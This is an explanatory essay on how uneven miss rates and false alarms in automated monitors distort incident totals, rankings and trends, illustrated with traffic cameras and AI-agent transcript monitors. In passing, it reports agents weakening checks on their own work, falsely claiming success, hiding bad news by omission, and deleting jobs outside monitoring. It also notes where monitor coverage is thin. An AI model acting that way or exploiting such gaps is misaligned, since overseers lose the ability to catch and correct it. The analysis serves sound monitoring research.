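# How uneven miss rates in automated monitors distort safety statistics, and how to correct them

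## What a monitor's incident count does and does not measure

An automated monitor reads records of some activity and flags those that appear to contain a safety incident. Organisations use the flags to produce statistics on how many incidents happen in a week, which kind is most common, and whether safety is improving. The monitor's mistakes carry over into these statistics. It misses some real incidents, and it usually misses a larger share in some categories than in others.

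In roadside camera systems, for example, software identifies pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles in the video, tracks them, and flags near-collisions between them. *Intelligent CCTV for Urban Design* (2026) describes one such system, built by a researcher named Pourhomayoun, that reports near-collisions at intersections in real time. Near-collisions are much more common than crashes, so engineers can use them to identify dangerous intersections without waiting for someone to get hurt.

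The other, newer example is how AI companies monitor the AI agents they use internally. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by itself, running commands and editing files, and its transcript is the log of what it wrote and did. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* explains that a separate model reads the transcripts afterward and flags suspicious activity, and human reviewers then judge the flags. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, described its own version of this process in April 2026. In its last step, researchers read about 50 agent runs a week by hand.

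Anthropic reports that internal monitoring caught rare cases of its model Mythos 5.1 working around safeguards. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, the research group Transluce ran a model judge over 8,600 coding sessions. It found severe "monitor evasion", meaning that the agent weakened a check on its own work without permission, in 1.9% of the sessions that came from a public dataset. Both "rare" and 1.9% describe what a monitor caught, and how much that differs from what the agents did depends on the monitor's error rates.

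### The two-by-two table

Suppose a company's agents produce 40,000 transcripts in a week, the monitor checks 10,000 of them, and careful human reviewers read the same 10,000 and find misbehaviour in 300. Hardly anyone could afford that much human review. The numbers are invented, but the layout is standard.

| | Misbehaviour | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 210 | 9,690 | 9,900 |
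| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

Every measure of a monitor's performance is a ratio of two numbers in this table, except coverage, which also needs the 40,000.

| Measure | Definition | Here |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | share of records that contain an incident | 300 / 10,000 = 3% |
| Flag rate (apparent prevalence) | share of records that the monitor flags | 100 / 10,000 = 1% |
| Recall (sensitivity) | share of real incidents that the monitor flags | 90 / 300 = 30% |
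| Miss rate | one minus recall | 210 / 300 = 70% |
| False-alarm rate | share of harmless records that the monitor flags | 10 / 9,700 ≈ 0.1% |
| Specificity | one minus the false-alarm rate | 9,690 / 9,700 ≈ 99.9% |
| Precision | share of flags that are real incidents | 90 / 100 = 90% |
| Coverage | share of all activity that the monitor sees | 10,000 / 40,000 = 25% |

Recall and precision have the same numerator, the 90 correct flags. Recall divides it by all the real incidents, precision by all the flags.

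The table omits agreement, a popular measure, because it can be high even for a monitor that misses every incident, if incidents are rare. The monitor and the reviewers agree on 90 + 9,690 records, or 97.8% of the total, but a monitor that never flagged anything would score 97%. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, object that developers almost always rate language-model judges by agreement with people and seldom by recall. They compared the automated quality check on a food-ordering agent with human review of every conversation. In one batch, the check caught 2 of the 9 recurring problems that people found. In a batch of 100 conversations, it flagged nothing, while the reviewers confirmed 23 separate defects. This was partly because the underlying model often wrote a note about a defect, but nothing connected its notes to the pass-or-fail result, so those defects were still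 missing from the count.

### Where the flag rate comes from

Flags come from two piles of records. Out of N records, N × prevalence contain an incident, and the monitor flags a share of these equal to its recall. The other N × (1 − prevalence) are harmless, and the monitor flags a share of these equal to its false-alarm rate. Add the two lots of flags, divide by N, and the result is

flag rate = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false-alarm rate

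With the numbers above, that is 0.03 × 0.30 + 0.97 × 0.00103, or 0.009 + 0.001, which gives the 1% in the table. The true prevalence is 3%, three times as high.

Whoever runs the monitor knows the left-hand side and, without further work, none of the three quantities on the right. A pair of figures from Anthropic shows the difficulty. One of its monitors flagged 0.3% of internal traffic early in the deployment of the model Mythos Preview. Later, after the company had switched to a version of the monitor that reasons in writing before it decides, the figure was 1%. Perhaps the agents behaved worse in the later period. Perhaps the new version missed less, or raised more false alarms; the flag rate by itself fits any of these. (Anthropic's table marks a lower figure on this traffic as better, which makes most sense if the company takes most of these flags for false alarms. A second stage of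 filtering throws out 95% of them.)

False alarms make up a larger share of flags as incidents become rarer. Suppose prevalence falls from 3% to 0.1% and the imaginary monitor stays the same. Of 10,000 transcripts, 10 contain misbehaviour, and the monitor flags 3 of them along with about 10 harmless ones. Precision drops from 90% to roughly 23%, though the monitor is no worse at telling misbehaviour from harmless behaviour. The flag rate falls only by a factor of seven or eight, despite the thirtyfold fall in prevalence, because the number of false alarms barely changes.

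### Why good flags say little about missed incidents

For the original 100 flags, 90 of them correct, the monitor's recall depends on how many incidents are in the unflagged records. If there are 10, the monitor has caught 90 out of 100 and its recall is 90%. If there are 210, recall is 30%, as in the table. If there are 810, recall is 10%. Precision is 90% in every case because it is calculated only from flagged records. A company can therefore truthfully report that 90% of its flags are correct whether its monitor catches most incidents or only a small fraction of them.

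Precision is also the cheap one to measure. Reviewers read the flags anyway, so after 100 transcripts they know it. Recall depends on the 210 missed incidents, which lie scattered among 9,900 transcripts that nobody has a particular reason to open. A reviewer who picks from that pile at random will come upon a missed incident about once in 47 transcripts, or roughly one a week at a pace of 50 a week. At a prevalence of 0.1% the same reviewer would need more than six months to find one. (An audit sample, which draws records with known probability from the unflagged pile as well, is the usual way to measure recall.)

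So effort tends to go into checking the flags. The Transluce researchers say they particularly wanted to avoid false positives among severe cases. They ran the judge on 100 randomly chosen sessions and spot-checked those it marked as severe, compared its verdicts with a small hand-labelled set, and then had a second model argue against every severe flag. This priority is reasonable for people who want to establish that severe misbehaviour happens at all. But a second check that sees only flags cannot add any, so it may improve precision but cannot raise recall. Provided most of the surviving flags are right, the 1.9% is nearer to a lower bound than to a best guess.

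Anthropic did look at some unflagged material. For its monitoring of training runs and the scoring of one automated evaluation, researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts. They chose a substantial minority of these by random draw, text search or other methods that did not rely on a model's score. They did not find many important misses, but researchers reading on that scale would probably notice a common failure and could easily miss a rare one.

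Indirect estimates of a monitor's recall need care. OpenAI has reported that its monitor flags every transcript that employees had independently flagged, an apparent recall of 100%. GovAI points out that this is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases. A city that tested its cameras against collisions reported to the police would have the same problem, because those collisions were hard to overlook. Companies also write artificial transcripts of misbehaviour and count how many the monitor flags. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged 96% of one such set and 72% of another, so the result depends a good deal on who wrote the test and how.

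### The reference label can be wrong too

All of this assumes that someone knows which records contain an incident. In practice, testers rely on a reference label, a judgement they treat as correct, which usually comes from a careful human reviewer. The label depends on how an incident is defined (for example, how close a car and a cyclist must come to count as a near-collision) and on what the record contains. The Transluce researchers called a case severe only if the transcript alone could prove it, and without the full codebase they could not always tell how much a skipped test mattered. Similarly, if a van blocks the camera's view of a cyclist, neither the software nor the person reviewing the video can see the cyclist.

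Reviewers also make mistakes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company's automated monitors flagged faulty training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false positives. Those environments stayed in use longer than they should have. In Zhang and colleagues' largest batch, reviewers raised 147 suspected problems, and a second round of checking, meant to refute them, confirmed 85 and explicitly rejected 22.

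Reviewer errors can make a monitor look either worse or better than it is. If reviewers wrongly dismiss 10 of the 90 correct flags, precision appears to be 80% when it is really 90%, and recall falls slightly, from 30% to 28% (80 out of 290). If they overlook 110 of the 210 incidents that the monitor missed, those incidents are left out of the count, and recall appears to be 47% (90 out of 190) when it is really 30%. The second error is more worrying because people and monitors may well find the same incidents hard to spot.

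### Even and uneven miss rates

The example put all 300 incidents in one category, "misbehaviour". Here we divide them into 200 false claims of success and 100 cases in which an agent disabled a check, and we consider two monitors.

| | Real incidents | Flagged, even miss rate | Flagged, uneven miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims of success | 200 | 60 (recall 30%) | 30 (recall 15%) |
| Disabled checks | 100 | 30 (recall 30%) | 60 (recall 60%) |
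| Total | 300 | 90 (recall 30%) | 90 (recall 30%) |

The monitor with the even miss rate shrinks both categories by the same factor. Its total is far too low, but false claims still make up two thirds of it, as they do in reality, and anyone who learns the recall can divide every count by 0.30 and be done. The monitor with the uneven miss rate yields the same total and the same overall recall. If the false alarms match too, its two-by-two table is identical. Yet it makes disabled checks look twice as common as false claims, when the truth is the other way round, and dividing everything by 0.30 leaves that error exactly where it was. (How large the distortion gets, in totals, rankings and trends, depends on how far apart the recalls are.)

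A monitor is likely to miss some kinds of incident more often than others. A cyclist, for example, is smaller than a lorry and easier for a parked vehicle to hide. In transcripts, the Transluce researchers found "lying by omission" harder to catch than active misbehaviour, since a judge has to check the whole transcript to establish that something never happened. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test set for transcript monitors, reports miss rates and false-alarm rates separately for safety and permission violations, specification gaming (meeting the letter of a task while defeating its purpose), and sycophancy and bias.

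Overall recall is therefore an average of the recall in each category, weighted by how common that category is. If the example had 100 false claims and 200 disabled checks instead, the uneven monitor's recall would rise from 30% to 45% with no change to the monitor. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) similarly warns that model judges' error rates can depend on the transcripts they read, so rates measured on one agent cannot in general be applied to another.

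Coverage, like the miss rate, can be even or uneven. If the 30,000 transcripts that the hypothetical monitor never read resemble the 10,000 that it did, then 25% coverage and 30% recall together capture 7.5% of all incidents, and missing coverage acts like a lower recall. Anthropic made a similar argument in April 2026, when it wrote that its gaps in coverage were probably closer to "a fixed reduction in classifier recall" than to a weakness its model would exploit. But even if the model doesn't exploit the gaps, incidents may be unevenly spread across them. The company's main monitor sampled 25% of the exchanges in which agents on its most common software took actions, and 0.2% of other internal traffic that showed signs of tool use. By sampling alone, a bad exchange of the first kind was 125 times as likely to reach the monitor as one of the second. A security blogger's commentary on the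 company's next report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), says that the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all happened where the sampling rate was 0.2%. It also says that agents running outside the monitoring deleted a large number of computing jobs, and that staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had extended monitoring to most other internal use of agents on its frontier models.

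## How unequal miss rates change totals, rankings and trends

Suppose a city's cameras watch a group of intersections for a year in which 100 near-collisions involve a pedestrian and 300 involve only cars. The monitor's recall is 0.4 for pedestrian events and 0.9 for car events, and for now it raises no false alarms. These numbers are invented, but real road data come later.

| | True count | Recall | Reported count | True share | Reported share |
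|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 100 | 0.4 | 40 | 25% | 13% |
| Car | 300 | 0.9 | 270 | 75% | 87% |
| Total | 400 | 0.775 | 310 | 100% | 100% |

The total is 22.5% too low, which a city might tolerate. But the pedestrian share is about half its true value, because 60 of the 90 missed events involve pedestrians. A city that divided its safety budget by these shares would spend about half as much on pedestrians as it intended.

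### Shares

The reported share of a category is its true count times its recall, divided by the sum of these products over all categories:

reported share = (true count × recall) / sum of (true count × recall)

For pedestrians that is 40 / (40 + 270), or 12.9%. Dividing the top and bottom by the true total gives a more useful form:

reported share = true share × (recall of the category / overall recall)

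So a category looks too large if its recall is above the overall figure and too small if it is below. With two categories, the one with higher recall always looks too large, but a third category with recall between theirs can look too large or too small. If we add 100 near-collisions with cyclists, at a recall of 0.6, overall recall is 0.74 and the cyclists' share appears to be 16% when it is really 20%. In another district with the same monitor, 300 pedestrian events, 100 car events and the same 100 cyclist events, overall recall is 0.54 and the cyclists' share appears to be 22%, although it is still really 20%.

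Biologists have the same problem when they use DNA sequencing to find out which bacteria a sample contains, because some species yield their DNA more easily than others. McLaren, Willis and Callahan (2019), in *Consistent and correctable bias in metagenomic sequencing experiments*, derive the same share formula, with "efficiency" in place of recall. In their example, a protocol detects three species with relative efficiencies of 1, 18 and 6. The third species makes up 33% of one sample and 20% of another, but its measured share rises from 24% to 42%, because the second sample consists mostly of the hardest species to detect.

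The error in the ratio between two categories is more consistent than the errors in their shares. The monitor's ratio of car to pedestrian events is too high by a factor of 0.9/0.4, or 2.25, whatever else the cameras record. McLaren and colleagues checked this on 71 laboratory mixtures of bacteria with known composition. The errors in ratios were consistent across mixtures, while the errors in shares varied widely in size and even in direction. This is good evidence for bacteria, because a species' cell walls are equally tough whichever other species are present. Recall may be less stable on a road, where pedestrians are harder to see when there are many lorries.

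### Rankings

Suppose category B is really more common than category A. The monitor will nevertheless put A first if

recall of A / recall of B > true count of B / true count of A

The ranking reverses only if recall is higher for the rarer category and the ratio of the recalls is larger than the ratio of the true counts. In the original example, recall is higher for cars, which are already the more common category, so the order stays correct but the lead is reported as 6.75 to 1 instead of 3 to 1. At an intersection with 200 pedestrian and 100 car events, the monitor reports 80 and 90, which reverses the order. Pedestrian events rank first in the reported counts only if they actually outnumber car events by more than 2.25 to 1.

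The condition is useful to someone who has only the reported counts and a rough idea of recall. A reported lead of 6.75 to 1 can be false only if recall for car events is more than 6.75 times recall for pedestrian events. Since recall cannot exceed 1, the monitor would have to catch fewer than 15% of the pedestrian events. If we know it catches more than that, we can trust the order without knowing either recall exactly. A lead of 1.2 to 1 is much less reliable because a much smaller difference in recall could reverse it.

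Rankings of places or AI models can be wrong in the same way when recall differs between them. *The gap between cause-of-death statistics and Household Registration reports in Shandong, China* compared two official sources on deaths in the province and calculated how much the cause-of-death data had to be scaled to match household registration in each of 262 local populations. The factors ranged from 0.9 to 2.5. For lung cancer, the correction raised the death rate by 55% in Binzhou and by 14% in Weifang, which moved Binzhou from 10th place to 3rd and Weifang from 3rd to 5th. Their order flipped because Binzhou's corrected rate is only 7% higher than Weifang's, while the share of deaths captured in the original data was about 36% higher in Weifang than in Binzhou.

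Within each place, the researchers scaled every cause of death by the same factor, so lung cancer's share of local deaths did not change. In effect, they assumed that miss rates differed between places but not between causes. If some causes are more likely than others to go unrecorded, the corrected table still contains the kind of error shown in the pedestrian example.

### Trends

In the city's second year, pedestrian near-collisions rise to 200 and car near-collisions fall to 200, so the true total is still 400. The unchanged monitor now reports 80 pedestrian and 180 car near-collisions, a total of 260, and the city announces that near-collisions have fallen by 16%.

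The reported total is the true total times overall recall, which has dropped from 0.775 to 0.65 because a larger share of events now belongs to the category the monitor detects poorly. This effect, called mix shift, can also reverse a trend. With 250 pedestrian and 200 car events, the true total would be up 12.5% on the first year, but the reported total (280) would be down about 10%.

A monitor like this one also distorts comparisons between safety measures. With the first year's figures as the baseline, a measure that prevents 50 car events lowers the reported total from 310 to 265 (14.5%), while one that prevents 50 pedestrian events lowers it only to 290 (6.5%). A city that judged the measures by the reported total would prefer the one that helps drivers, even though both prevent 50 near-collisions.

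Whether mix shift creates a false effect or only noise depends on how overall recall varies. *How bias affects DA results*, a guide to comparing bacterial samples, distinguishes three cases. If overall recall is stable from sample to sample, the estimated change is correct. If it varies at random, the estimate is noisier. If it varies with the condition being studied, the estimate is systematically wrong, and more samples do not help. The guide illustrates the third case with a simulation of 50 samples and 10 species in two environments, where the most easily detected species also increases the most. This makes the estimated changes for all the other species too low. One that increased slightly appears to decline, and three that hardly changed appear to fall steeply. A before-and-after comparison of a street redesign would have the same problem if the redesign changed the balance between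 pedestrians and cars.

The easiest protection is to follow each category separately, because a constant recall cancels out when a category is compared with itself. Reported pedestrian events doubled, from 40 to 80, and reported car events fell by a third, matching the changes in real events. Constant recall also cancels out of changes in the ratio of pedestrian to car events, so the monitor correctly shows that ratio tripling. Only the total and each category's share of it are distorted.

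This works as long as recall within each category stays constant. A new version of the monitor can change it, and so can a change in the mix of events within the category. Suppose the 0.4 for pedestrians averages 0.5 by day and 0.2 after dark, with two thirds of the events by day. If half of the events start to happen after dark, recall drops to 0.35, and 100 pedestrian events produce 35 flags instead of 40. Finer categories help, but each contains fewer events.

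Trends are among the things people most want from transcript monitors. One purpose of *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* was to learn whether misbehaviour is becoming more or less common in real use. Omissions are harder to catch than active lies, so if agents began to leave out bad news instead of lying about it, a monitor's count would probably fall even though the agents were no more honest.

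The causes of a trend can be hard to separate, as a study of chatbot conversations shows. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) had Claude models rate 1.5 million conversations from one week for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a user comes away with distorted beliefs or hands over moral judgements and personal decisions to the AI. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and less than 1% of those on software. In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, the rate appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Two new Claude models came out around then, but Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the rise to them, and list a change in who gives feedback as one possible explanation.

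That explanation could hold without any measurement error. If conversations on relationships grew from 5% to 10% of the data at the expense of software, the overall rate would rise by at least 0.35 percentage points even if the AI treated people no differently. This rise would be real, unlike the city's 16% fall. Unequal recall could also distort the trend. A screening model discarded most of the conversations before the main rating, and in tests it kept almost 90% of those with a moderate or severe problem. If it keeps 95% of them in one domain and 70% in another, a change in the mix of domains also changes the share of problems that the count misses.

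Such shifts also affect daily figures. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe how the image-sharing platform Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. A language model labels a fresh random sample every day. In many policy areas, they report, labelling decisions and changes in the mix of topics move the daily figure more than sampling error does, so a larger sample would not remove the main causes of variation.

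### Weighting by harm

So far, a near-miss with a pedestrian has counted the same as one between two cars, although pedestrians have less protection. If a pedestrian event counts ten times as much, the first year's true harm is 100 × 10 + 300 × 1 = 1,300 units. The events the monitor flags account for 40 × 10 + 270 × 1 = 670 of those units, or 52%. The monitor therefore catches more than three quarters of the events but only about half of the harm. As the weight on pedestrian events increases, the share of harm it catches falls toward 40%, its recall for those events.

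The second year looks very different on this scale.

| Change from first to second year | True | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian events | +100% | +100% |
| Car events | −33% | −33% |
| All events | 0% | −16% |
| Harm | +69% | +46% |

Harm rises by 69%, from 1,300 units to 2,200, in the year for which the city announced a fall. Weighting the reported counts shows the right direction here but still understates the rise. The monitor now detects only 45% of the harm. The weight of ten is a judgement about how bad each kind of event is, and it can't be derived from measurements of recall.

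Pinterest's figure weights each post by how many people see it, so a post seen by a million people counts a million times as much as one seen by a single person. Dobi and colleagues point out that the relevant recall is then weighted too. If the model makes more mistakes on widely seen posts than on obscure ones, a test on a convenient set of posts will give the wrong recall for the published statistic, even if it measures unweighted recall correctly. The same applies to a monitor of AI agents that catches most cases of misbehaviour but misses the few that do most of the damage.

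### When false alarms outweigh misses

The errors described so far make counts too low, but false alarms raise them, and for rare incidents they can easily outweigh the misses. *Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning* (Kloos, Karch and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which software looks for solar panels in satellite pictures of roofs. It correctly classifies 98% of roofs with panels and 97% of roofs without them. In a town of 1,000 houses, 100 of them with panels, it correctly counts 98 and wrongly adds 27, for a total of 125. In a city ten times the size with the same share of panels, it reports 1,250 instead of 1,000, so the error remains 25% even with more data.

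Dobi and colleagues give a formula for the size of this error. Write θ for prevalence, r for recall and f for the false-alarm rate. The flag rate is then θr + (1 − θ)f, as in the previous section. Subtract θ to get the error, divide by θ to express it as a share of the truth, and the result is

relative bias = f/θ − (1 − r + f)

The bracket is essentially the miss rate, and it can lower the count by at most 100%. The term f/θ has no such limit and grows as incidents become rarer. In the paper's example, prevalence and the false-alarm rate are both 0.1%, and recall is 0.9. Out of a million views, 1,000 are of forbidden content, and the labeller flags 900 of these. It also flags 999 of the 999,000 harmless views. The count is therefore 1,899, about 90% too high, and more than half of the flagged views are harmless.

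If recall in this example falls to 0.5, the count drops to 1,499, which is closer to the true number. If recall falls to zero, the count is 999, which is almost exactly right even though the labeller missed every violation.

In a similar case, survey researchers have argued for decades over how often American civilians use a gun in self-defence, with estimates ranging from 108,000 to 2.5 million times a year. *Defensive Gun Uses*, an analysis of a national telephone survey, points out that for such a rare event a small proportion of false reports can produce a large overestimate, even if everyone who did use a gun conceals it. The gap alone does not show which figure is wrong, but *Defensive gun use*, a later study based on news reports, gives a strong reason to suspect the high figures. It notes that the private surveys behind them imply that people defending themselves shoot about 200,000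 criminals each year, twice the number of all firearm injuries and deaths that hospitals and morgues see.

For any pair of error rates there is one prevalence at which false alarms and misses cancel:

break-even prevalence = f / (1 − r + f)

False alarms and misses cancel out at one particular true rate. Below that rate the raw count is too high, and above it the count is too low. For the solar-panel software the rate is 60%, far above the share of roofs with panels in most towns. In Dobi and colleagues' example it is just under 1%.

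Each category has its own prevalence, recall and false-alarm rate, so a raw count can be too high in one category and too low in another. In the first year at the intersections, suppose the cameras record 20,000 pedestrian-car encounters and 600,000 car-car encounters. The monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless encounters of each kind.

| | Encounters | True near-collisions | Correct flags | False alarms | Reported count |
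|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 20,000 | 100 | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Car | 600,000 | 300 | 270 | 600 | 870 |

The pedestrian count is 40% too low and the car count is nearly three times the true count, although the false-alarm rate is the same for both. Events occur in 0.5% of pedestrian encounters, above the pedestrian break-even point of 0.17%, and in 0.05% of car encounters, far below the car break-even point of 0.99%. False alarms reduce the pedestrian share of all reported events from 13% to 6%.

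Dobi and colleagues write that for rare violations the false-alarm rate matters more than recall. This is true of the car events here but not of the pedestrian events, although both are rare. The false-alarm rate matters more only when f/θ is larger than the miss rate, which is 0.6 when recall is 0.4.

False alarms also distort trends, even when each category is followed separately. If real car near-collisions halve to 150, the reported count falls only from 870 to about 735, because the 600 false alarms remain. If traffic grows by 10% and real near-collisions do not increase, the count rises by 60 because there are more false alarms.

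It therefore matters whether a published figure counts raw flags or only those a person has confirmed. If careful reviewers remove the false flags from the 930, the counts return to 40 and 270. A raw count can be too high or too low, and confirmation prevents only the first error.

Monitors that companies built to catch incidents are particularly unsuited to raw counting, because companies may reasonably accept a high false-alarm rate in exchange for high recall. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) cites an earlier experimental set-up in which human reviewers could check 2% of an AI agent's runs. If one run in 1,000 involved misuse, a monitor that flagged 2% of harmless runs would produce about 21 flags for every real case. A stricter threshold lowers the false-alarm rate, but if some harmless runs get the monitor's highest possible score, no threshold can exclude them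 without excluding every run. Good precision on a test set doesn't show that a monitor will be precise in real traffic, because test sets contain a far larger proportion of misuse.

Some published statistics about AI systems concern events rare enough for these errors to matter. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and 0.01% contain possible signs of psychosis or mania. If these are raw flag rates, false alarms on one harmless message in 20,000 would account for a tenth of the first figure and half of the second. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change its numbers significantly, and that it has to tolerate some false positives to get useful recall. The ranking of the two categories would probably stay the same, but their sizes are much less certain.

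An incident can also end up in the wrong category. Suppose the monitor files 15 of the 270 car events it catches under "pedestrian", perhaps because someone was standing at the kerb. Leaving false alarms aside again, it reports 55 pedestrian and 255 car events. The pedestrian count looks more accurate than before, but only because it includes 15 car events. *VA-Calibration* (2026) deals with this problem in cause-of-death statistics, where an algorithm assigns a cause from an interview with the dead person's caregiver. It uses a table of the probability that a death from each true cause receives each possible label. The diagonal of the table holds the recall for each cause, and the other cells hold the probabilities of each wrong label.

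Errors in rating common categories tend to inflate the counts of rare ones, and severity grades are a typical example. Sharma and colleagues report that more than 95% of their model's ratings fell within one level of the human rating on a four-level scale. Severe cases of the most common type, in which the AI may distort a user's view of reality, made up 0.076% of conversations. An error of one level can turn a moderate case into a severe one. If moderate cases were ten times as common as severe ones, and the model rated 5% of them one level too high, they would add 50% to the severe count.

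## Pedestrians, cyclists and cars in road safety data

Recall gaps as wide as the one in the invented example (0.4 versus 0.9) occur in practice. Most road injury statistics come from police reports, and the police, like a camera, record some kinds of injury much more often than others. Hospital records can be used to check these reports, because badly hurt people go to hospital whether or not anyone called the police.

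### Police records and hospital records

In Umeå, Sweden, one hospital and its outpatient clinic treat nearly all acute injuries for about 150,000 people. Björnstig, Bylund and Björnstig (2017), in *Vehicle-related injuries in and around a medium sized Swedish City*, compared the hospital's 2013 records with police records. These are the figures for people hurt on public roads.

| | Treated | In police records | Recall | Share of treated | Share of police records |
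|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclists | 420 | 33 | 8% | 55% | 14% |
| Car occupants | 242 | 148 | 61% | 32% | 64% |
| All road users | 767 | 232 | 30% | 100% | 100% |

A city would give priority to car occupants if it used the police figures and to cyclists if it used the hospital's. The rankings differ because police recall is nearly eight times higher for car occupants than for cyclists, while injured cyclists outnumber injured car occupants by only 1.7 to 1. The hospital treated 193 cyclists with more than minor injuries, including those hurt off the public road, while the police knew of 33 injured cyclists in all. Cyclists accounted for 58% of the hospital bed days.

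Only 5% of the cyclists had collided with a car or other four-wheeled motor vehicle, while three times as many blamed an icy road. A cyclist who slips on ice has little reason to call the police because no other driver is involved.

Police records seem to cover pedestrians better than cyclists. Björnstig and colleagues put police recall for pedestrians at 59%, but they divide 19 police records by all 32 pedestrians treated, including those hurt off public roads. The police seem to have recorded all 17 who were hurt on public roads. These numbers are tiny, but *Poor correlation between sources on vulnerable road users* (2025) also found more cyclist injuries in hospital data and more pedestrian injuries in police data. Safety reports often combine the two groups as "vulnerable road users", which would hide this difference.

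The gap shrinks once we leave out crashes without a motor vehicle, as we would expect if those crashes explain most of the missing cyclists. In *Underreporting and selection bias of serious road traffic injuries*, Branion-Calles, Godfreyson and colleagues linked police reports, insurance claims and hospital admissions in British Columbia for 2015 to 2019, and kept only collisions with a motor vehicle. Police records contained 61% of the drivers admitted to hospital, 48% of the pedestrians and 46% of the cyclists.

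Even this smaller gap may not be real. The researchers had to identify the person in a police report to match it with a hospital admission. They could identify every driver in the police files, but only 73% of the seriously injured pedestrians and 77% of the cyclists. A patient whose police report lacks usable details therefore counts as missed by the police. If the unidentifiable reports belong to hospital patients as often as the others do, police recall rises to about 66% for pedestrians and 60% for cyclists, which puts the drivers' 61% between the two.

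Whether the police miss a larger share of drivers or of pedestrians depends just as much on which injuries the reference counts as serious. When the reference includes every serious injury found in any of the three sources, police recall is 12% for drivers, 25% for cyclists and 36% for pedestrians, and drivers drop from the highest recall to the lowest. Most of the drivers in that larger total come from insurance claims, where an injury can count as serious without a hospital stay. Only 8% of the insurer's serious driver injuries matched a hospital admission, compared with 35% of its serious pedestrian injuries.

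Unequal recall has probably distorted trends as well. The Brussels Times' *Severely injured traffic victims 'seriously underestimated', report finds* reports that in Belgium the number of people in hospital after road crashes fell by 21% between 2005 and 2019, while the police count of serious injuries fell by 44%. In 2019 there were four hospital patients for every serious injury in the police statistics, and seven among cyclists. A shift from car injuries to bicycle injuries would therefore make the police figures fall too fast. Such a shift has occurred in recent years. Cyclists made up 37% of the seriously injured in 2016 and 49% in 2024, according to newmobility.news' *Vias* (2026), an account of a report by the Belgian road safety institute Vias. At least 43% of the seriously injured cyclists in 2024 had crashed with no other road user involved.

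But a change in the mix of patients can hardly explain the whole difference. If the police had kept recording the same share of injuries in each group, cyclists would have had to go from none of the hospital patients in 2005 to about half of them in 2019. The police probably also recorded a smaller share of similar injuries over time.

A police total for serious injuries can be about right even when the police wrongly include some people and miss others, because the errors can offset each other. For Belgium in 2023, ETSC's *Hospital data reveals four times more serious road injuries than police records* (2026) gives 3,270 serious injuries in police data and 3,348 hospital patients whose injuries met a medical standard for "serious". This close match doesn't show that the police records are accurate, since the two totals may count different people. In British Columbia, half of the drivers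 the police listed as seriously injured had no matching hospital admission, while the police missed 39% of those who did go to hospital.

Recall usually rises with severity. For *Completeness of police reporting of traffic crashes in Nepal*, researchers had shopkeepers log the crashes they saw. The police had recorded only 19.6% of the crashes, but every death in the shopkeepers' logs. Deaths aren't always a safe count, though. On one Pakistani highway, *Differences in police, ambulance, and emergency department reporting of traffic injuries* estimates that the police recorded one in ten injuries and one in five deaths. Nor do complete death counts settle priorities: in the Netherlands, cyclists are about a third of road deaths but 71% of serious injuries in hospital data for 2021, according to SWOV's *How are serious road injuries distributed by transport mode?*

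American cities often use police data to decide which streets to fix first. In *Equitable Estimation of Accurate High Injury Networks (HINs) for Vulnerable Road Users*, Pande, Majumdar and Kantorowski (2026) compared such data with ambulance records in San Luis Obispo. The ambulance records included many pedestrians and cyclists injured near the university campus who were missing from the police data, which were skewed toward main roads and the city centre. In some districts of San Francisco, more than half of the collisions reported to 911 never appeared in the official crash data. Some of those collisions may have been too minor to include, so the San Luis Obispo comparison is stronger evidence.

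### What detectors and cameras miss

Cameras don't depend on anyone calling the police, but the software that reads the video misses some people. In *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023), Li, Chen and colleagues ran eight pedestrian detectors on 8,311 street images. On average, the miss rate was 20 percentage points higher for children than for adults. The gap was only about 1 point between men and women and less than half a point between people with dark and light skin, although at night the detectors missed noticeably more women than men. The test included only pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall and barely obscured, so the gap for children appeared even among fairly easy cases.

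Those detectors are now old, but *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight, including versions of the more recent YOLOv12, and still found that miss rates varied with a pedestrian's posture and with which parts of the body were hidden. Hiding the legs, as a parked car does, raised miss rates more than hiding the head or upper body. The detector with the lowest overall miss rate also had the smallest differences between groups, so reducing those differences need not make a detector less accurate.

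On *PAVE* (2025), a driving dataset, a YOLO detector did better on cars, trucks and people than on bicycles and motorcycles. The researchers attribute this to distance and partly blocked views. They report average precision, which combines precision and recall over many confidence thresholds, so it can't be used directly to correct a count.

A detector's recall on single images, even when measured accurately, doesn't give its recall on near-collisions. Suppose a detector misses a child in half of all video frames. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing her in all 30 frames of one second is about one in a billion. If it misses her because she is behind a van, it probably misses her in every frame. Measuring how many near-collisions a system misses therefore requires testing it on whole events.

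An early test of this kind, *Automatic Estimation of the Exposure to Lateral Collision in Signalized Intersections* (2010), compared software with people who marked moments of dangerous interaction in ten minutes of peak traffic, and broke down the results by where the traffic came from.

| Origin of traffic | Marked by people | Flagged by software | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 218 | 229 | 92% | 87% |
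| E | 137 | 111 | 77% | 95% |
| N | 111 | 132 | 94% | 79% |

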